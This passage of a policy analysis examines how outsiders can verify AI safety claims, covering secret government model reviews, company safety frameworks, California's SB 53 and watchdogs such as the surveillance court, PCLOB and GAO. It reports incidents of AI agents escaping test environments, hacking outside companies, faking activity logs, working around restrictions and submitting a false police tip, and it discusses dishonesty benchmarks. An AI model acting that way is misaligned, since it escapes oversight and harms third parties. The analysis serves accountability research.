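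Its complaint also draws a contrast with an accident at OpenAI. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent research organisations published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy pointed out that safety researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The order's text gives some reason to doubt that it does, because a benchmark of how well a model can attack computers may not show whether the model would do so without being asked.

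The first records came quickly. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, posted on 15 September, Marcus (2026) published extracts from 132 pages that the White House's science office had handed over. Almost all the text was blacked out. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, could learn little from the pages except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. The number of pages released is therefore a poor measure of how much the office disclosed.

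In a court filing the same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The index that came with the government's refusal in October contained more information than the 132 pages. Of its 30 entries, 28 are messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model". Outsiders can infer from these entries that the government had treated at least one model as covered and was approving partners five weeks before the date on the finished framework, both of which a Glomar response would have hidden.

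The index lists only one record on legal authority, a draft of an executive order on AI security dated 24 May, which the government is withholding as privileged. The order that Trump signed cites no particular statute, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. There may be a legal opinion elsewhere, since the search covered only four agencies, but nobody has yet publicly specified the legal authority for the review process.

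In early December 2026 the framework was still secret, and there appears to have been no ruling on whether the government may keep it secret. On 3 December the White House published deadlines under a separate voluntary accord, including one for six companies to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

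## AI companies' claims to follow their own safety rules

While the US government keeps its reviews of frontier models secret, outsiders depend largely on what developers report. A developer usually says it tested a model under its own safety framework and found it fit for release. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google and xAI have similar documents. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would follow these frameworks. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks breaches of such promises, and argues against the companies.

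### How a framework produces a claim

In its safety framework, an AI company sets a threshold, a level of capability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks unaided. The company tests each new model for that capability, and someone there judges whether the results put the model over the threshold. If they do, the framework calls for safeguards, such as blocking certain requests or protecting the model's weights from theft, and sometimes for a halt. The company then publishes a report, often called a system card, saying that it followed the framework.

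| Step | What the company does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Decides how capable a model must be to need extra protection | The published definition, which may be vague |
| Test | Measures the capability | Some scores, seldom the full tests or logs |
| Judgement | Decides whether the results cross the threshold | The conclusion, and whatever reasons the company gives |
| Safeguard | Adds protections or halts work | Restrictions in the public product, which anyone can probe, but little of what happens inside the company |
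| Published report | States how it applied the framework | Everything except the redactions |

In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). An admission like this is more credible than a reassurance, because it is embarrassing and slows the company down. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the test, judged the result and chose the safeguard, and outsiders had only its word that the pause took place.

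Judgement is the hardest step for outsiders to see. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *Index* urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also finds it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A system card may report the final decision without revealing that the company's own safety staff disagreed.

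### What California makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) turned these voluntary frameworks into legal duties on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. One of the world's best models could fall below the computing threshold if it were trained more efficiently. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

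A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its models internally. The law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject and to comply with what it wrote, but sets no thresholds of its own. When a large developer releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this without releasing the tests themselves.

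Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company might explain that it removed two paragraphs on how testers got past the model's safeguards so that nobody could copy the method, which is much more useful to a reader than an unexplained gap. But SB 53 does not require any official to compare the redacted and full versions, so an excessive redaction would probably be discovered only if the Attorney General investigated.

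Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure rules. Reports of "critical safety incidents" also go to the office in confidence, within 15 days of discovery. The public can't obtain either document through a records request, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

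### The law on false claims

SB 53 also bars large developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their compliance with their own frameworks, and bars all frontier developers from making one about catastrophic risk from their models. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

That exception protects only statements. Failing to comply with the framework is a separate violation, and the law provides no such defence for it. Suppose a company sincerely but wrongly believes that a model is below a threshold, announces that it has followed its framework, and releases the model without the required safeguard. The company has still broken the law by releasing the model, even though its announcement may be lawful.

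Either violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. According to the legislature's analysis, the maximum was $10 million before the late amendments. A developer that stood to gain $50 million from a false claim, as in the earlier example, would still profit after a $1 million fine, even if discovery were certain. But penalties can add up across several violations, and a public finding that a company lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Outsiders can therefore learn little about how the military uses a company's models from the company's claim to comply with SB 53.

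Employees are most likely to know that a claim is false. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing "covered" employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

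SB 53 defines "covered" employees narrowly, as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the late amendments removed contractors altogether. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these changes. Its title slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects other employees who report a violation. But an employee outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law, such as a release they think could kill people, has much weaker protection than a colleague on the team. SB 53 protects neither of them for going to a journalist, so even a successful report may never reach the public.

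### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same model and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

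The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each of their riskiest models. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks, so officials can see much that the public cannot. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, a much stronger incentive to be truthful than California's $1 million penalty.

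| Rules | What the public sees | What officials see as well | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The framework, and summaries of tests on released models | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The framework | Incident reports | From January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where they help to manage risk | The full framework, model reports, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

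As of early December 2026, no penalty under any of these rules appears to have been made public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It adds that the state still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation.

### The first real test of SB 53

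OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, and the incident ended in the attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Although this was an obvious case for the law to cover, OpenAI could apparently have stayed silent and still truthfully claimed to have met California's reporting rules.

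Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws define the same four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena were uncertain whether there had been deception, because nobody had reported whether the agents tried to hide what they did. Later that summer the research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The risk condition is still hard to satisfy, and it is awkwardly circular, since officials may need the report to find out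 whether the incident met it.

OpenAI disclosed the breach and, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, also told the European AI Office. In August the company, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

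On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case could show whether general consumer law applies to a developer's reassurances about safety, and it may make some of the evidence public.

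### xAI and the 50% limit

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Gallagher recounts that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a MASK score of 71.9%.

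xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to this model because it had designed the model for coding. There is something to this defence. MASK mostly tests what a model says in conversation, and a company might reasonably worry less about that in a programming tool. Gallagher answers that a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, poses a greater risk of escaping human control. A programmer also has reason to care if a coding agent lies about whether its program passed the tests.

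Whoever is right about the risk, the exception would be more convincing if xAI had written it into the rule before it had a score to explain. Anyone who read the framework the week before the release would have expected the limit to stop a model with this score. Outsiders could see the conflict only because the rule and the score were both public, so the dispute was over what the rule meant rather than over the facts. No law yet required xAI to obey its framework.

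xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a reported score of 49%, just inside the limit. If a test has 1,000 questions, luck alone could easily move a score by a point or two, so this result hardly establishes that the model lies less than half the time. It also illustrates how little a pass can mean, since few people would call a system honest because it lied in only 49% of such tests.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

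The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI came after SB 53 had taken effect, so more was at stake. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project interpreted that classification as requiring safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

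OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous" and saying it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model with high cyber capability could also work autonomously over long periods. This is a plausible purpose, because a model that can act alone for days has more opportunity to do damage unnoticed. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous.

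OpenAI's interpretation is also a problem because the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards apply only to models with that ability, and nobody can reliably test for it, a dangerous model might never trigger them. A more cautious rule would assume a model has the ability until a test could rule it out.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and outsiders could reasonably read safety frameworks the same way. Otherwise a developer benefits from writing vague rules and deciding what they mean after it sees the results. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute over a framework's meaning before a model's release. After release, only the Attorney General could ask a court for a penalty under SB 53.

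In both cases the critics relied on the companies' own published documents. They had less evidence when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had done further evaluations that confirmed the model was safe to launch. That may be true, but it is a bare compliance claim. Google attracted less criticism than xAI and OpenAI partly because it had disclosed less, and a company that noticed this could conclude that it is better off disclosing less.

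### Anthropic changes its own rule

A developer can also keep its compliance claim true by rewriting its framework. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of "if-then" commitments, under which the company would put a matching safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause.

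A claim that a company follows its safety framework needs to specify the version of the framework, just as a claim about a model needs to specify the version of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson could have truthfully said "we follow our Responsible Scaling Policy" in both January and March 2026, but the company would have been committing to much less in March. If a model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, continuing to develop it would have broken the policy in January but might not have by March.

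Anthropic gave plausible reasons for loosening its safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that it could not bind itself alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". On this view, a strict rule can distort a company's judgement of what its systems can do, and outsiders may learn more from honest reports under a looser one. But they can no longer rely on Anthropic's promise to predict what it will do when safety becomes expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges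 to pause even if rivals do not.

Another of Gallagher's criticisms affects how to read Anthropic's statements about its framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, the law would enforce only a policy that requires little, and not Anthropic's more detailed one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their legal framework within 30 days, so outsiders can follow the changes, but the law does not stop a company from weakening its rules.

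Version 3 also introduced regular risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Anthropic publishes these reports with redactions, but the policy provides for outside reviewers who, in some circumstances, read them with few or no redactions. Readers of the public version can see that something is missing, but they have to rely on such a reviewer to learn whether it would change the conclusion.

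An auditor could not fix weak rules. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to pass. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as happens in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that it is a strength of SB 53 to be open-ended, since the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best practice. The two views are compatible if specialists outside the companies write the rules and revise them often.

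### Incidents that a company must first notice

A developer can report only the violations it discovers. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, when a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) note in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and that Anthropic did not detect the break-ins when they happened. If someone had asked the company in June whether its tests stayed within bounds, it could have sincerely given a false answer.

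On 9 October, Anthropic also reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

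The police could hardly have discovered the cause themselves. The tip had been marked as spam, and nothing obvious distinguished it from the false tips that people send. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its servers, because hundreds of agents breaking in leave traces that a technology company's security team looks for. Outsiders are likely to notice dramatic incidents but miss small ones, which might have warned them that a developer's controls were failing.

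SB 53 does little to make companies detect problems quickly. Its 15-day reporting limit starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that takes months to notice one can still report on time. The good-faith exception may also protect a company's statement that it knows of no violations, if the company reasonably believed it.

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor guide to its safety, because it depends on how many the company detects. One developer's models might misbehave 20 times in a year, and the developer might detect and report 16 of the cases. Another developer might have 100 cases but detect and report only 10. The second would look safer to anyone who counts disclosures. It would help if companies also reported how much activity they monitored and how often they caught misbehaviour they had planted as a check.

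### An outside report card

The Future of Life Institute's index gives outsiders a comparison of AI companies that the companies did not write themselves. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators, with evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their marks. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks: how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge.

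Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, despite the change to its pause commitment. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. It criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, which fits what happened with Grok Code Fast 1.

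These grades measure the quality of a company's rules and practices more than whether the company follows them. The reviewers worked from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, so they couldn't independently check tests or safeguards inside the companies. Each of the seven reviewers chose how to weigh the evidence, and their individual marks are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The grades also don't depend on documents alone. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a D- for frameworks without having published one, and according to the index, their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

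The institute has strong views about AI risk, and one indicator, outside the frameworks category, records whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. This is a reason to look at the separate categories before relying on the overall grade. Anthropic's disclosures and the attack on Hugging Face both came after the cut-off date, so they could not affect any company's marks.

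## Watchdogs and courts that see the evidence in private

The experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute worked from public documents and a survey, but some official bodies can read the secret evidence. A committee whose staff hold security clearances, or a judge reading in private, examines files that the public may never see and then announces a conclusion. Outsiders have in effect delegated the checking, so they need to decide how far to trust the committee or judge.

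Officials often cite this kind of oversight when they defend a secret programme. They say that it is lawful, and add that Congress, the courts or an inspector general oversees it. How much the addition should reassure anyone depends on what these bodies can see, who can dismiss their members, what they can order an agency to do and how much they can publish. In the United States, five kinds of body do most of this work for intelligence and defence:

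| Body | Access | Independence | Power | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's intelligence committees | Classified programmes, which agencies must report to them | Elected members, often from the President's party | Subpoenas, budgets, new laws | Little without declassification |
| Inspectors general | Records of their own agency | The President can dismiss them after notifying Congress | Investigate and recommend | Public reports, minus classified parts |
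| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Works for Congress under a head with a 15-year term | Recommend | Publishes most reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programmes | Five members by law, at most three from one party | Recommend | Public reports, minus classified parts |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the government submits | Federal judges with life tenure, whom the Chief Justice selects | Binding orders | Little until the government clears an opinion |

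None of the five is strong in every column. The surveillance court can forbid a programme, but it has no investigators. The GAO publishes most of its findings, but agencies can ignore its advice.

Members of the intelligence committees may know that an official's assurance is false and be unable to correct it. When Senator Ron Wyden questioned James Clapper about the NSA in 2013, Wyden sat on the Senate committee and already knew the answer. He could not publicly contradict Clapper's false answer without revealing classified information. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the chamber, but a member who discloses secrets there risks losing access to them.

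Inspectors general know their agencies well, and some have looked at AI. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed the Pentagon's AI office and found that a lack of policy had caused confusion between that office and the department's chief information office. President Trump dismissed the inspector general who issued the review, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate anyone.

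The GAO's head is harder to remove, since only Congress can do it, so the choice of a new one has lasting effects. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists a November hearing for the nominee, Eric Ueland, who ran legislative affairs in Trump's first White House.

### How the NSA misinformed the surveillance court

Two of the surveillance court's opinions provide the best-documented test of private review. In May 2006 the court first allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what was said. The court's main condition was that the NSA could search the records for a number only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to terrorism.

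The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which it compared every day with the incoming records. The government told the court that the numbers on the list met the standard. In January 2009, after Justice Department lawyers questioned the practice, the government admitted that most did not. Of the 17,835 numbers on the list, the NSA had approved only 1,935 under the standard.

Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the NSA had broken the programme's privacy rules so often and so systematically that they had "never functioned effectively". The NSA said its staff had thought the standard applied only to archived records, which Walton found hard to believe. It also said that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. Until September, Walton made the agency get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

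The second opinion concerned Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The court had approved the NSA's collection from the internet's main cables, believing that the agency took only messages to, from or about its targets. In May 2011 the government disclosed that the equipment often captured a whole bundle of messages, possibly someone's entire inbox, if one of them mentioned a target.

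The NSA then examined a sample of about 50,000 captured items by hand. Judge John Bates estimated from this sample that the agency was acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year, out of more than 250 million. In October 2011 he held that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He noted that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme. The NSA tightened its rules, and the court approved the new version in November.

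In these opinions, the secret court did more than approve whatever the government wanted. Both judges read technical explanations sceptically, rejected some of them and forced changes. But the court learned of each problem only when the government admitted it, in the first case after more than two and a half years of inaccurate reports. Walton told the Washington Post in 2013 that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". The opinions cover only the misdescriptions the government admitted, so nobody can say how many others it never noticed or never disclosed.

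A small calculation shows how much this dependence can matter. Suppose that a watchdog with accurate information clears 95% of compliant programmes and 20% of non-compliant ones, like the strict auditor in the earlier example. Its approval would raise an outsider's belief in compliance from 70% to about 92%. Now suppose that agencies misdescribe half of the non-compliant programmes, deliberately or not, and that the watchdog, just as careful as before, clears 95% of those. It would then clear more than half of all non-compliant programmes, and its approval would raise the outsider's belief only to about 79%.

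The public learned about the opinions in August and September 2013, when the government declassified them. Edward Snowden's leaks had begun that June, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was suing for the records under FOIA. Before the government released the opinions, an official could truthfully have said that a federal court supervised both programmes, and a listener would not have known what the court thought of them.

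Congress has since required the government to review the court's most significant opinions for declassification. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, argues that the released opinions, though partly redacted, have made the public much better able to judge whether surveillance is legal. Patel reasons that if the government can publish so much about programmes it once hid completely, it can probably reveal more about national security AI than people usually assume.

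### An oversight board with one member

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine counterterrorism programmes from outside the agencies that run them. Its most effective review was its January 2014 report on the phone records programme. The board's five members could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Three of them concluded that the programme had no adequate basis in law, and the other two published their disagreement. People who couldn't see the files could therefore learn where the members who had read them agreed and disagreed. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

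The Board now has one member, Beth Williams, a Republican. Trump dismissed its three Democrats in January 2025, and PCLOB's *Events and Press* page still named no member other than Williams in mid-November 2026. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it cannot conduct business as a board without a quorum.

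LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a judge declared their dismissals null and void that May. The judge, Reggie Walton, had written the 2009 surveillance orders. The statute does not expressly require the President to have a reason for removing a member, so the dispute is over whether the Board's structure and purpose imply that requirement. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling pending an appeal. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court then put the appeal on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar case. The appeal was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*,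 urged the court to side with the dismissed members.

The Board's staff have continued to publish reports. One from April 2026 praised the intelligence value of Section 702 shortly before the programme was due to expire. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes how the report also warned that the FBI might be searching the collected data for Americans too rarely and so missing threats. FBI searches had dropped from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The Board had historically concentrated on misuse of the programme, so readers need to know that its membership had changed before the 2026 report. A campaigner at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the report "a BethCLOB report". A Board spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the full Board had adopted in October 2024.

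In another recent report, the staff criticise the FBI, concluding that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little effect on where the bureau puts its resources. This finding should count for more than the praise of Section 702, because a watchdog that wanted to please the administration would have little reason to publish it. But neither report includes the votes or dissents that made the 2014 findings so informative.

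Europeans also rely on the Board, which has a role in the safeguards under which the European Union lets companies send personal data to the United States. Williams met the responsible EU commissioner in July 2026 to discuss that role. Europeans who hear that an independent American board checks these safeguards might not realize that it has only one member.

### What the GAO found in ten Pentagon projects

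The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review of the Pentagon's approach to "Responsible AI" on 14 October 2026. Its auditors could ask questions that the public can't. The public needs them more at the Defense Department than at other agencies because the department does not have to submit the inventory of AI uses that the others do, as GAO noted in earlier work on generative AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, though officials thought the true number was probably higher.

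The GAO applied the Pentagon's own standard. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for Responsible AI, and a plan the following year divided them into 64 pieces of work. The tenets are non-binding guidance. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo was "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that its staff should carry it out. An official who departs from a tenet breaks no rule, so the findings below are not findings of illegality.

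The GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one project, such as a tool for recognising targets or processing surveillance. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Six said their teams had identified risks in operating their system.

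In military procurement, "requirements" means the specification of what a system must do. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials said no requirements matched the tenets. This suggests that the specifications left out the tenets, not that they contradicted them. A team could still test and monitor such a system carefully, but a contractor might be able to meet the specification without doing so.

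Some of the uncertainty is also understandable, because several projects were at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned for monitoring. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. All ten had done something about governance, and nine had set up an oversight body or begun to. The GAO cautioned that the ten projects it selected can't show how common any of this is across the department.

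The review relied heavily on what officials chose to report about their own projects. Their admissions deserve more weight than the seven assurances that monitoring would take place, because those assurances are predictions by people with a stake in the review's conclusions.

The findings about the department's own oversight depend less on self-assessment. By February 2026 the division that promotes Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to settle problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026 the department's records showed that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but the GAO confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had done neither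 by 22 October.

The survey ended in August 2025, 14 months before the public could read about it. During those months, the United States went to war with Iran, and Hegseth's January 2026 memo changed what the department means by Responsible AI. According to the GAO, the term now includes his demand for models free of suppliers' usage limits. Because the meaning has changed, a claim to meet the department's standards now has to include a date, as with Anthropic's rewritten policy.

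Despite these limits, the review gave outsiders information they could not have got from the department. Before October, if a spokesperson had said that the Pentagon builds its AI according to six published tenets, critics could only have voiced suspicion.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security, argues that AI will make all of these watchdogs less effective. Deeks set out the argument in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* and developed it in a 2025 book. National security decisions are already a black box, because the government classifies them and courts mostly defer to it. AI systems are a second, because their users and even their programmers often cannot explain why a system made a particular recommendation. An overseer with every clearance can see the classified material but may still be unable to find out why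 the system recommended what it did.

Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials, and that outside reviewers help to correct for this. Reviewers will find that harder to do if they can't tell whether an AI tool complied with the law, or who is to blame for its errors. The agency's own lawyers will have the same trouble, particularly when a contractor trained the model on data the lawyers can't trace. Congress may not know that AI played a part in an incident, and so may not know that there is anything to investigate.

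Suppose an AI model had chosen the 17,835 numbers on the NSA's alert list. A judge could still have counted from the records how many of them an analyst had approved. But the court's standard required a suspicion that someone could articulate. If the model had produced only a score of 0.93 for a number, neither the analyst nor the judge could have stated the reason for suspecting it. Deeks's argument about the second box is therefore stronger for rules that require reasons than for rules about outcomes, such as a maximum error rate, which a watchdog can test without knowing how the model works.

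Deeks proposes that Congress pass a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law that requires the President to report covert actions to the intelligence committees, and create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. The book also suggests an expert oversight board, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel calls this kind of body critical because it would be independent and have access to classified information. The existing Board has reviewed airport face recognition, but Patel thinks its mission and resources would have to grow significantly before it could check national security AI in general.

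Patel doubts that the reporting rules for covert action would transfer easily to AI. Those rules are designed for separate, reportable events, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. Congress would have to decide which of those decisions it wanted to hear about. It might also lack the staff to understand the reports, or be unwilling to act on them because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China.

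A more basic objection to the proposed AI board is that a President could empty it. The President emptied the existing board within days of taking office. Changing the quorum rule would not easily solve this. If a board needs three members to act, a President can stop it from acting by dismissing most of them, but if it needs only one, a single remaining member can speak for the whole board. A joint committee would avoid this problem because Congress would choose its members, though they would face the usual party pressures. Either body would have difficulty recruiting, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that make them or hold shares in those companies.

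A more modest alternative is to give existing bodies technical staff and better information. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government relies on AI in an application. Patel is not sure that it would, and suggests that Congress require the government to supply this information. The court also periodically reviews the ground rules for Section 702 and could use those reviews to examine any AI in that programme. Because the government would be reporting its own error rates, the court would need someone able to test them.

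### Algorithms that the other side cannot inspect

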